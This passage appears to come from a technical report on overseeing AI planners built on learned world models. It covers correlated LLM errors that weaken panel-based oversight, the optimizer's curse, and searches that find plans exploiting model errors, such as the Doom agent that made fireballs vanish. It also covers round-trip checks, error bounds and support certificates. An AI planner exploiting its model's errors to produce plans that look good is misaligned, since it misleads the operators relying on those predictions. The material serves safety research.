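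A planner can use strong disagreement among copies of a model as a reason to avoid an action or ask for help. But agreement about a long or unusual plan is weak evidence that the plan is safe, because the copies learned from the same data and have the same structure.

### How often language models make the same mistake

An overseer who asks language models from different companies may not get independent opinions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think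 Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable.

Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of this pattern. If the key is wrong, strong models will agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong. This matters most for the best models, because they make few real mistakes. Errors in the key are unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since weaker models share errors too.

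Shared errors limit the accuracy of a majority vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, including most of those the vote got wrong.

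More recent models show the same tendency. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models judge which of two responses was better. The table shows the results for 400 pairs. The open-weight models, which anyone can download, were much smaller than the frontier ones.

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent models | Accuracy of majority vote |
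|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| 6 frontier models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| The 6 frontier and 5 open-weight models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Errors were about as correlated between frontier models from different companies as between models from the same company, with average correlations of 0.42 and 0.40. The correlation between frontier and open-weight models was much lower, at 0.07. Yet the panel with the least independent errors was the most accurate, because its members were individually much more accurate. The equivalent number of models measures how much a panel gains over its own members, so an overseer can't use it alone to choose between panels.

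Forecasting errors can be correlated even when the forecasts are unrelated, because each error is the forecast minus the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters independently pick probabilities at random, with a standard deviation of 20 points around 50%, and half of the events happen. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.86. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions, and concluded that they behave like a single forecaster with some noise. But that correlation reflects both shared mistakes and events that nobody could have predicted. Averaging the models' forecasts removes neither, but only the shared mistakes suggest that a different kind of model could do better.

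Numerical estimates avoid this problem when the true answer is fixed and knowable. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models to questions that call for rough numerical estimates. Averaging 30 answers from the same model reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. If the answers had been independent and unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

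The models then saw one another's answers and revised their own. After three rounds, the spread within a team had fallen by 93%, but the error its members shared had barely changed. Anyone who saw only the final answers would have mistaken them for a strong consensus. Discussion helped the epidemic modellers because it clarified the question, whereas these models mostly converged without becoming more accurate. All 15 models were small by current standards, so larger ones might gain more from debate.

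### Building a more independent ensemble

An overseer can't make models fully independent, but some choices help more than others.

1. **Vary the data and methods before adding copies.** In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), the error correlation was 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models in the same family and 0.47 across families. Changing the family helps, but a model that learned from different measurements may help more.

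2. **Include a different kind of model.** Suppose three networks have an error correlation of 0.6, which makes them worth 1.4 independent models. A fourth similar network barely changes that figure. A hand-written water-balance model with equally large errors, but a correlation of only 0.1 with the networks, raises it to 1.95.

3. **Measure the correlation on known outcomes.** Company names are a poor guide to it. The overseer should include the most unusual conditions on record, since models that err independently on ordinary nights may all fail in an extreme storm.

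4. **Choose models for what they add to the group.** *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that picking the most accurate models is the best strategy if their errors are independent. When errors are correlated, a slightly less accurate model can be more useful. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among five models. Grok 4 was only third in accuracy on its own, but leaving it out of the best team cost more than leaving out any other member. The test had only 113 questions, which the researchers also used to pick the best team, so the result is provisional.

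5. **Collect every forecast before the models see one another's.** The overseer can then clarify the question and ask for a second round, but should keep the original answers and measure the spread from them.

6. **Give a model less weight only if it fails a test.** The overly sensitive climate models lost influence because they conflicted with observations. If an overseer drops a reservoir model just because it disagrees with the other nine, the ensemble will look more certain, and it may have lost the only model that includes frozen ground.

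## Testing the model under the planner's own search

A model can predict new storms well, agree with several other models, and still be wrong about the plan that reaches the overseer. In ordinary tests, someone other than the planner chooses the situations, but in use the planner tends to pick plans that the model overrates. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of world-model safety that the planner's search determines which parts of the model matter most. The overseer therefore has to test the model and the search together.

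### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who always choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if none of the estimates is biased. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. Its error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's error. If the estimates are unbiased, the best option's error averages zero, so the chosen option is overestimated on average or, at best, estimated correctly.

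Suppose many plans are equally good and the errors in their estimated values are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1. The plan that looks best is then overestimated by about 1.5 on average when there are 10 plans, 2.5 when there are 100, and 3.2 when there are 1,000. The average overestimate grows slowly and never exceeds √(2 ln N) for N plans, a standard bound that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses. For all 17 million hourly schedules for the reservoir, it would be about 5.4.

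Suppose every schedule the AI considers would actually cost $35,000 on average, and the error in the predicted cost has a standard deviation of $4,000. Releasing the water under the standing rule costs $31,000, so the operators should reject all of these schedules.

| Schedules compared | Average predicted cost of the apparent best | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $35,000 | $35,000 |
| 10 | $28,800 | $35,000 |
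| 100 | $25,000 | $35,000 |
| 1,000 | $22,000 | $35,000 |

The operators would correctly reject a single schedule 84% of the time, but an AI that searched 1,000 schedules would almost always appear to have found a large saving.

The curse is weaker when the plans differ in true value, because the best one is then more likely to be chosen on merit. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment falls from 0.85 to 0.54, and with a gap of two it falls to 0.21. These figures are from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of an error in their simulation. The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05, which overstated how quickly the disappointment shrinks.

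The model's errors can change the ranking of plans only if they differ from plan to plan. If the model overvalues stored water by the same amount in every schedule, the same schedule still comes first.

### How a search finds the model's errors

The calculation assumes that the planner samples plans without regard to the model's errors. A real search does worse because it keeps sampling near the plans that look best, and can concentrate on a region where the model is wrong. In an early demonstration, the 2018 paper *World Models*, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs inside a learned model of the video game Doom. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed, but these didn't work in the real game.

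Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents inside a model of a game. In the least random version of the model, the agent survived for an average of 2,086 time steps out of a possible 2,100. In the real game it survived for 193, fewer than the 210 achieved by random moves. Adding randomness to the model made its errors harder to exploit. At the best setting, the agent survived for 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the game. Ha and Schmidhuber called the first agent's strategy adversarial. Similarly, a plan is adversarial if the model predicts it will succeed, it fails when carried out, and the planner found it because its search favoured the model's errors.

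A more accurate model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examined 55 *Management Science* papers that reported gains from data-driven decisions. All but two used a predictive model to estimate what would have happened under the new decisions. The usual defences of these estimates were that the model was accurate, stable and well calibrated, that the type of model was flexible enough, that past decisions had been random, or that one model chose the decisions and a second, trained on separate data, evaluated them. Bastani and colleagues constructed examples in which all of these defences hold and the estimated gains are still badly inflated.

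Researchers simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities, and built it so that no assignment rule could beat a random one. The standard method still gave an estimated rise in employment of about 60%. A model's errors can be small on average over past decisions but large for the unusual decisions that a new rule favours. Two models trained on separate halves of the records can share such errors, so checking one against the other may not reveal them. Real programmes may still produce gains. After seeing this critique, one group of refugee researchers established gains with a method that doesn't rely on a model's predictions.

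An agent trained inside a world model can also go wrong without any sign of it in the model. Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, trained an AI player inside a learned model of a battle game with ten heroes. In several runs, the player's success in real games collapsed within a few updates, and nothing measured inside the model tracked the collapse. The player had begun to avoid fights in real games. The model had predicted the right number of destroyed towers in games like those it was trained on, but too many by a factor of 1.79 in the player's own games. Retraining the model on the player's latest real games brought its prediction within 16% of the true number.

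### When a longer search makes the plan worse

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, November 2026) provides the most direct evidence about planners. It studied published world models in simulated tasks. In one task, Wall, an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms to reach a goal. The planner searches the same way as RoboJEPA's, with 300 action sequences at each step. It ranks them by the distance between the predicted final scene and a picture of the goal.

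On 148 problems, the researchers carried out the planner's current plan after every search step, rather than only the final plan as usual, starting from the same position each time. Success peaked at 56% after 11 steps, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling over the first 30 steps, so anyone watching only the model's predictions would have thought the plan was still improving.

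Early in the search, the planner chose between plans mostly on real differences in cost. After 10 steps, 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. After 20 steps only 44% did, so the planner was choosing mostly on the model's errors.

Tian and colleagues traced the errors to a mistake in the training data. The agent moved two units per unit of action in the images but one in the recorded positions, and the model learned both. The model's error on held-out data looked normal, presumably because those data contained the same mistake. The planner exploited this mismatch by choosing actions that were too large. When the team retrained the model on corrected positions, success rose from 39% to 82%.

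The researchers use the term "adversarial rate" for the share of problems that some earlier plan had solved but the final plan failed. They measured it for thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems solved earlier, and in the other six it failed on at most 8%. The rate may somewhat exaggerate the harm, since a borderline plan can succeed at one step and fail at the next by luck. On Wall, 82% of the problems had a successful plan at some step, though no single step solved more than 56%. The fall from 56% to 39% is a cleaner measure of the harm from the extra search.

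Tian and colleagues tested whether scores from the model could flag its bad plans. On problems that the planner had solved at some point, they measured how often each score rated a failing plan as more suspicious than a successful one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The predicted cost was right 51% of the time on Wall and 55% on Cube, a task in which a robot arm moves a block. Scores that measured how unusual the predicted scene looked reached at most 63%. The planner had selected each plan because its predicted outcome looked like the goal, so the predicted outcomes of good and bad plans looked alike.

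Some of the failing plans used actions larger than any in the training data. Forbidding such actions is easy, and it raised success on Wall to 52% but slightly lowered it on Cube, where most of the bad plans combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

### The round-trip check

Tian and colleagues repaired the planner with what they call a round-trip check. A small second network looks at two consecutive predicted states and infers what movement would take the agent from one to the other. The planner compares this with the movement in the plan and adds a penalty for any mismatch:

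penalised cost = predicted cost + λ × (planned movement − inferred movement)²,

averaged over the plan, where λ sets the size of the penalty. For the reservoir, suppose a plan releases 5 points of water while 3 points flow in, but the model predicts that the level will fall by 6 points. That fall would need a release of 9 points, so the plan and its predicted result don't fit together.

The models in the study predict one state for every five actions, so the check compares only the sum of those actions. Stepping right three times and left twice ends in the same place as stepping right once and waiting, so no network could recover the sequence of actions from the two end states.

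The table gives the results for the seven combinations that lost the most problems. CEM is the planner described above, and MPPI is another widely used one.

| World model and task | Planner | Solved problems lost | Success without the check | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM, Wall | CEM | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWM, Reacher | CEM | 47% | 37% | 41% |
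| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWM, Cube | MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWM, Cube | CEM | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | CEM | 14% | 71% | 75% |

In the two main CEM tests, the check added only 0.2% to planning time on Wall and 3.1% on Cube. On Wall, it did better than stopping the search at its best step (56%) or penalising disagreement within an ensemble (61%). *Seeing Through the Illusion* (2026) describes a similar comparison for robots between a proposed action and the motion inferred from the imagined future.

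The check has limits. It brought no significant gain for planners that rarely lost a solved problem, and in one case success fell from 67% to 52%. It also tests only whether a plan agrees with its own prediction, not whether the prediction is true. If the reservoir model leaves out frozen ground, the planned release can match the predicted level perfectly while the real level rises much further. A long enough search may also find bad plans that pass the check. When Tian and colleagues doubled the number of search steps on Wall, success with the check fell from 76% to 65%.

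### When more search helps

Planners sometimes need to search more. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, found that a larger search with the same model raised success on Push-T, the block-pushing task, from 12.5% to 67.4%. *IMWM* (2026) reports that planners can fail even when the model's predictions are replaced with perfect ones, because the search never tries a good plan.

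*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to tell whether a plan failed because of the search or the model. The test uses the model to score a known solution to the problem. If that solution scores better than anything the planner tried, the search missed it. If the planner's failed plan scores at least as well, the model is at fault.

On Push-T, the search had missed a better-scoring solution in 29 of 34 failures with one model and 23 of 28 with another. On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, all 67 failures with the first model came from the model itself. The planner's scoring rule ranked a success above a failure 94% of the time there when the researchers applied it to real outcomes, but only 54% of the time, little better than guessing, when they applied it to the model's predictions.

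This difference affected what extra search achieved. A search four times as large raised the first model's successes on Push-T from 62 to 70 out of 96. On Metaworld it lowered the predicted cost on 108 of 112 tasks, yet the same model's successes went from 45 to 43. (A second model's rose from 27 to 34, which could be chance.)

The diagnosis applies only to the exact system tested. When Jia and colleagues stored the first model's numbers at lower precision, a common way to reduce the computing resources a network needs, the share of Push-T failures caused by the model rose from 22% to 80%. Missed solutions also don't prove that a longer search is safe. Jia and colleagues found that most failures on Wall were missed solutions, but in tests by Tian and colleagues, a longer search on Wall made the plans worse. The overseer therefore has to test how changing the search affects the plans.

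### A procedure for costly or irreversible plans

Some plans, such as one for operating a dam during a storm, can't be tried 30 times under the same real conditions. For these, the overseer can save the planner's best plan at several levels of search effort and run each one in an independent simulator, such as a hand-written water-balance model. If the planner is a language model, search effort might be the number of draft plans it compares or how long it reasons. The results in the table are invented.

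| Schedules searched | Cost predicted by the AI's model | Cost in the independent simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $29,000 | $30,000 |
| 100 | $26,000 | $28,000 |
| 1,000 | $22,000 | $33,000 |
| 10,000 | $18,000 | $47,000 |

As the search grows to 100 schedules, the costs predicted by the AI's model and the simulator both fall. Beyond that, the AI's model predicts further savings while the simulator's costs rise, so the extra search is probably exploiting errors in one model or the other. The overseer should check what the plan chosen from 10,000 schedules does differently. If it relies on something physically doubtful, such as emptying the reservoir faster than the gates allow, the AI's model is probably wrong. Until someone has explained the difference, the overseer has no good reason to accept a plan from the larger searches.

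The planner must not be able to search against the simulator, or it will find plans that exploit both the simulator and the AI's model. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that a learned simulator may be useful for ranking ways of acting but unsafe for optimising them. The simulator should also have a different structure from the AI's model and use different data. Using the simulator's results to choose how much the planner searches is a mild form of selection, so the final plan needs a check on simulated storms that weren't used to make that choice. In Kieto's project, the version of the player that looked best won 45% of the games used to compare versions but only 34% of new ones.

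The overseer can also limit the search, for example to schedules similar to those operators have used before. Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, improved planning by keeping plans close to the training data. *Back on Track* (2026) reports that a similar restriction reduces exploitation without eliminating it. If the model is bad enough, it may be better not to use it to choose plans at all. Jia and colleagues solved 127 of 168 new Metaworld tasks by averaging the actions in the 30 most relevant excerpts from expert demonstrations, but at most 87 when they used the model to pick one of the 30. However, averaging solved only 3 of 64 problems on Wall, where demonstrations pass through the door at different times.

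Another precaution is to rank plans by their average result across plausible versions of the model, as *Uncertainty-Aware Selection of Online Algorithms with Simulator Ensembles* (2026) proposes. Suppose one schedule costs $20,000 if the storm arrives on time or an hour late, but $80,000 if it arrives an hour early. If the three arrival times are equally likely, the schedule costs $40,000 on average. A steady release that costs $30,000 in every case ranks higher, but a planner that simulated only an on-time storm would reject it.

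Finally, the overseer should correct the winning plan's predicted value for selection. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula that moves the winner's estimate back towards the average of all the candidates:

corrected value = average + h² × (estimate − average),

where h² is the share of the variation in the estimates that reflects real differences between plans. Suppose 100 schedules have an average predicted cost of $35,000 with a standard deviation of $5,000, and the model's error has a standard deviation of $4,000. The true costs then have a standard deviation of $3,000, since 3² + 4² = 5², and h² is 9/25, or 0.36. The best schedule has a predicted cost of about $22,500. After correction this becomes 35,000 − 0.36 × 12,500 = $30,500, so the apparent saving over releasing the water shrinks from $8,500 to $500.

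The same bias appears when an AI proposes one plan at a time and the overseer sees only those that are predicted to beat the reference plan. The earlier schedules actually cost $4,000 more than releasing the water, but the few that pass this filter appear to save about $2,100 on average.

The correction requires an estimate of the model's error on plans like these, and past forecasts may understate that error for plans the search has selected. The formula also assumes that the errors are independent of the plans' true values. *Valuing Winners* (2026) adds that the best correction depends on whether the decision-maker wants to estimate the chosen option's value accurately or to choose the best option. The overseer can treat the corrected saving as a rough upper limit, but still has to compare it with the model's possible error before accepting the plan.

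### What only real execution can test

An independent simulator can't reveal a mistake it shares with the AI's model, such as leaving out frozen ground, however much the overseer varies the search. Past records can help only if people have already done roughly what the plan proposes. Even if operators had tossed a coin every hour to decide whether to hold or release water, a particular 24-hour schedule would come up only about once in 17 million days.

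Practice problems give direct evidence about the planner, but they may be easier than the real problem. One combination that Tian and colleagues tested solved 46 problems and lost none, but its adversarial rate could still be as high as about 6%. All their tests were in simulators, where a failed plan does no harm and the agent can return to the start.

Frequent replanning can also make a planner look more reliable than its individual plans. In a maze task that Zhang and Li tested, the planner succeeded 77% of the time with a single plan and 91% when it could observe the result of each action and plan again. The success rate with replanning is the relevant one for a robot that can back out of a dead end, but the overseer should use the single-plan rate for a decision that nobody can reverse, such as demolishing a dam.

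## Comparing a plan's predicted gain with the model's possible error

After the correction for selection, the best of the 100 reservoir schedules saved only $500 compared with releasing the water. A model can easily be wrong by more than that, so the overseer needs a rule for when a predicted saving is large enough to act on. One rule is to accept a plan over the reference plan only if its predicted advantage exceeds the largest combined error the model could have made about the two plans.

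In the original decision, the model predicts that holding the water will cost $11,000 less than releasing it. Suppose the overseer has established that the model understates the risk of an overflow after holding by at most 0.8 percentage points, worth $8,000, and overstates the risk after releasing by at most 0.1 points, worth $1,000. The errors then total at most $9,000, so holding is at least $2,000 cheaper in reality and the plan passes. If the first error could be 1.5 points, the errors could total $16,000 and the plan would fail. The operators would then keep to their standing rule because nobody has established that holding is better, even though it might be.

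### Deriving a bound on the error

The hard part is finding a limit on the error that the overseer can defend. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from September, derives one for plans with many steps. It measures the model's error by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event:

TV(P, Q) = max |P(B) − Q(B)| over all events B.

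Suppose the model gives a 70% chance that the water level falls overnight, 28% that it rises safely and 2% that it overflows, and the true figures are 68%, 27% and 5%. The largest difference is 3 percentage points, so the distance is 0.03.

Now suppose a plan lasts H steps and earns a reward between 0 and R at each one. The bound takes three steps to derive:

1. At any single step, the model can be wrong about the reward or about the next state. A wrong next state does most harm when the model moves probability between the best and the worst possible futures. The resulting error is at most the total variation distance times the gap between those futures, and that gap is at most R times the number of steps left.
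2. The error in the plan's predicted total is exactly the sum of its one-step errors, averaged over the states that the plan really visits. If the model knows the rewards exactly and its distance from the truth never exceeds ε, the total error is at most Rε[(H − 1) + (H − 2) + … + 1] = RεH(H − 1)/2.
3. In the worst case, the model overrates the new plan and underrates the reference plan. The true advantage is therefore at least the predicted advantage minus the bound for each plan.

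The overseer accepts the plan if its predicted gain over the alternative is greater than the sum of the two plans' error bounds. Adding the bounds is cautious because the model may make similar errors about both plans, and those shared errors cancel in a comparison.

Zhu and colleagues extended the test to an AI that replans as it goes. At each step, the AI compares following the reference plan immediately with taking its proposed action first and then following the plan. If it takes the proposed action only when that action passes the test, its average result can't be worse than the reference plan's, though a single run can be.

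### How the error grows with the length of the plan

The table shows the bound for rewards from 0 to 1 and a distance of 0.01 at every step.

| Steps | Highest possible total | Error bound per plan | Predicted advantage needed | Tighter error bound per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 100 | 49.5 | 99 | 36.6 |

Over 10 steps, a plan with a predicted advantage of 1 would pass. Over 100 steps, the advantage would have to exceed 99 out of a possible 100, so almost no plan could pass. To approve a 100-step plan with a predicted advantage of 10% of the maximum, the overseer would need a distance below about 0.001.

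Researchers have known about this growth since Kearns and Singh proved a result called the simulation lemma in 2002. As *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, the lemma's bound grows with the square of the planning horizon. Part of that growth comes from the method of calculation. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, pointed out that the usual argument counts the same probability more than once, because a prediction that has already diverged from reality can't diverge again. Their correction replaces the bound with

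H − [1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ]/ε,

which gives the last column of the table.

An example adapted from theirs reaches this tighter bound exactly. A machine earns 1 at every step and never breaks down, but the model gives it a 1% chance of breaking down for good at each step. Over 100 steps the machine earns 100, while the model predicts 63.4. Many real systems recover from small deviations. For example, a reservoir that is slightly too full today may be back to normal next week. The bound ignores this recovery, so it can reject safe plans.

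### Why accuracy alone doesn't settle a choice

An error of just over one percentage point could reverse the reservoir decision, and a much smaller one is enough when two actions are nearly equal. Suppose one action succeeds 50% of the time and the model predicts a 50.1% chance of success for another. If the second action's true chance is 49.9%, an error of only 0.2 percentage points makes the model rank the worse action first.

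A large error can also be harmless. A reservoir model might predict the water level perfectly but always get the clouds wrong. Every scene it predicts would differ from the real one, so its total variation distance from the truth would be 1, the largest possible. Yet its estimate of every plan's value would be correct, because the clouds don't affect the cost. An overseer using the bound would reject this model, but could avoid doing so by measuring errors only in quantities that affect the decision.

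Zhu and colleagues also showed that a model approved for one choice may not be accurate enough for another, even on the same task. For example, it may be accurate enough to show that an action with a 75% chance of success is better than one with a 25% chance, but not to choose between two actions that both succeed about 25% of the time.

### How much evidence the test needs

To use the bound, the overseer has to know how large the model's error can be. Zhu and colleagues worked out the number of samples for a system with D states and m pairs of a state and an action. An engineer puts the real system into each state, takes each action n times and records what happens. With a probability of at least 1 − α, these samples are enough to approve every plan with a normalised margin of s if

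n > (2/s²)[D ln 2 + ln(4m/α)].

The margin is the predicted advantage minus the bound calculated from the model's true error. The normalised margin is that difference divided by RH(H − 1). The first term in the brackets arises because D states can form 2ᴰ events, and the estimates must be close for all of them.

With 100 states, 1,000 pairs, α = 0.05 and a normalised margin of 0.1, the engineer needs about 16,000 samples per pair, or 16 million in total. That margin is very large, equivalent to an advantage of 9 out of a possible 10 over 10 steps with rewards from 0 to 1. An advantage of 1 would require about 1.3 million samples per pair.

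Better statistical methods could reduce these figures, but halving the margin will always roughly quadruple the evidence needed. Zhu and colleagues proved a lower limit on the evidence any test needs. If an action succeeds either 51% or 49% of the time, no test can tell which with 95% reliability from fewer than about 1,650 observations.

For a single decision, running both plans and comparing the results may take far less work than auditing the model. If the new plan beats the reference plan by an average of 10% of the maximum over about 600 paired trials, we can conclude with 95% confidence that it is better. Auditing the model makes more sense when a trial would be dangerous or when many decisions can share the audit. In a small simulated system, one audit of 664 samples covered 200 later comparisons, which would have taken 350,400 samples with a fresh audit each time. The shared audit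 bounds the model's error for every plan at once, so it remains valid however the planner searches.

### Setting the threshold from past decisions

Most real systems have too many states for such an audit. The overseer can instead measure how wrong the model has been about similar decisions, using a method called conformal calibration. Suppose the overseer has 99 past cases in which the true difference between two plans became known. The overseer ranks the model's errors in predicting that difference by size and uses the 95th smallest as the threshold. If that error is $8,000, a new plan passes only if its predicted advantage is above $8,000. When the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that any of the 100 cases could equally well have been the new one, the model's error exceeds the threshold at most 5% of the time.

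This guarantee limits harmful approvals to 5% of all the plans that the AI proposes, not 5% of those that pass. If only a tenth of the proposals pass, up to half of the approved plans could be harmful. The method also needs at least 19 cases for a 5% limit and at least 999 for a limit of 1 in 1,000. With fewer, the threshold is infinite and every plan fails.

### The tool-use experiments

Zhu and colleagues first tried their approach on small simulated worlds with 16 states. When the AI accepted every change its model predicted would help, 5.1% of 11,520 requests led to a harmful choice. Requiring the predicted advantage to exceed the error bound cut this to 0.3%. When they had collected little data, the strictest version of the test sometimes rejected every change.

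They then applied calibrated thresholds to language models that call software tools. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3 8B, wrote a command. A second network, Qwen-AgentWorld, acted as the world model. It proposed a revised command and predicted the consequences. They calibrated the threshold on 20% of the requests and tested it on the rest. The table shows average success on three benchmarks.

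| Rule | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Never accept a revision | 63.5% | 74.0% |
| Always accept | 50.8% | 50.7% |
| Accept if the world model's answers are consistent | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Accept if the advantage exceeds the calibrated error | 91.6% | 92.0% |

Trusting the world model every time was worse than ignoring it, and the calibrated rule did best. However, some of the published figures for the competing rules contradict each other. On one benchmark, a rule based on the world model's confidence accepted 99.5% of Llama's revisions. Its success rate should be within half a percentage point of the rate for accepting everything, but the reported rates are 35.1% and 22.5%. The consistency rule's figures have a similar problem. The results support selective trust in general, but the size of the calibrated rule's lead is uncertain.

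### Why a failed plan doesn't show what went wrong

When a plan fails, the overseer will want to know whether to repair the model or the planner. Zhu and colleagues proved that the overseer may not be able to tell which one caused the failure, no matter how many times they watch the system fail.

The proof uses a two-step plan, an action followed by its reward, and the reservoir example has the same form. Before a storm, the operators can hold the water, open one gate or open both. The model predicts a $1 million flood whatever they do. The planner compares only holding and opening one gate, and it holds if the two look equally good. Since the model predicts the same flood for both, the planner always holds, and the reservoir always floods.

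In reality, opening both gates always prevents the flood. If opening one gate would also have prevented it, the model's error caused the entire loss, because an accurate model would have led the planner to open one. If opening one gate would have achieved nothing, the planner caused the entire loss by never considering both. The records are the same in either case, because they cover only nights when the operators held the water, and the model predicted those nights correctly. Any estimate of the planner's share of the loss could therefore be wrong by at least $500,000, and using the records to choose between the two explanations is no better than tossing a coin.

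Opening one gate on enough stormy nights would reveal the cause. In 400 pairs of simulated worlds built with this ambiguity, the researchers identified the cause 50% of the time from the original records and 100% of the time after testing the untried action. Jia and colleagues could separate search failures from model failures because they already had a solution the planner had missed.

### Support as a condition of trust

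The untried gate is an extreme case of poor support. CURE, a method from November 2026, makes support part of the test for approving a decision. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, developed it for world models that predict the result of an action as a video. For each alternative action, they calculate

certificate = predicted gain over the alternative − model error × support gap.

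The model error is the model's typical error on recorded cases, after subtracting any error common to all the actions. The support gap is based on the ratio of how often the planner takes each action to how often that action appears in the records. It is the root-mean-square difference, over the records, between this ratio and the same ratio for the alternative. A planner that relies on a rarely recorded action has a large gap. A decision passes if no certificate falls below zero by more than a chosen tolerance.

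Suppose the AI would always hold the water, with a predicted gain of $11,000 over releasing it and a model error of $3,000.

| Share of past nights on which operators held the water | Support gap | Penalty | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | $6,000 | $5,000 |
| 5% | 4.6 | $13,800 | −$2,800 |
| 0.5% | 14.2 | $42,500 | −$31,500 |

The model and its prediction are the same in every row. The penalty grows because an average error is a less reliable guide to the model's error on an action that rarely appears in the records.

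When the certificate fails, CURE also helps to choose a remedy:

1. The developers train an ordinary version of the model and two reweighted ones. The first reweighted version gives more weight to rare actions, a method from *Automatic, Debiased, and Invariant Counterfactual Generation under General Interventions* (Kim, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The second gives more weight to the actions that the planner favours.
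2. If no version passes and the planner's choice depends on poorly covered actions, they collect new data on those actions.
3. If any version passes, they use the one with the largest margin.
4. If the model still can't separate the best actions, they run more simulations, provided that the records cover those actions. If not, they collect data.

The main test was a simulated robot that pushes blocks across a table. The researchers measured regret, the value lost by not choosing the best action, on a scale where the best available action scores 0 and a random one averages 1. The certificate approved 22% of decisions, and these had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. The 22% of decisions with the sharpest predicted videos did worse than the rest, with an average regret of 0.49 compared with 0.26.

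The best remedy depended on how many of the recorded clips departed from the robot's usual action. When 5% did, reweighting cut the regret from 0.25 to 0.14. When only 0.5% did, reweighting did not help, and extra simulation left the regret above 0.68. Collecting 300 new clips of the missing actions cut it from 0.73 to 0.29, while collecting 300 of the robot's ordinary behaviour cut it only to 0.38.

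The certificate is useful mainly for identifying a minority of decisions that are safe to automate. Only 4% of decisions passed with the poorest support, and 37% with the best. For a single decision, the certificate covers only alternatives that appear often enough in the records, so it can't rule out that an untried action would be much better.

Refusing to use a model can improve results. *CausalNav* (2026) describes a similar test on two standard control problems. The test accepted the model's plans in 7 of 10 training runs for balancing a pole on a cart, and rejected them in all 10 runs for swinging up a pendulum. In earlier pendulum trials, forcing the system to use the model's plans had either made no difference or lowered the score by 3% to 4%.

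### Hidden reasons behind past actions

CURE assumes that each action's effects can be learned from the records. This assumption fails when the reasons for past actions weren't recorded, a problem statisticians call hidden confounding.

Suppose the soil above the reservoir is dry on half of stormy nights and wet on the others. Holding the water leads to an overflow on 1% of dry nights and 9% of wet ones. The operators can see the soil, so they hold on 90% of the dry nights and 10% of the wet ones, but nobody records the soil's condition. On the nights when they held, the reservoir overflowed 1.8% of the time. An AI that learned from these records would recommend holding every stormy night, since 1.8% is below the 3.1% limit, but the true risk of doing so is 5%.

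Support is excellent in this example because the operators held on half of all nights, so checking it wouldn't reveal the error. Testing the model on other records wouldn't either, since they have the same bias. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025) make the general point in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* that ordinary methods learn the wrong quantities from such records. Their proposed repair uses other recorded variables as stand-ins for the hidden one, but it works only under certain mathematical conditions.

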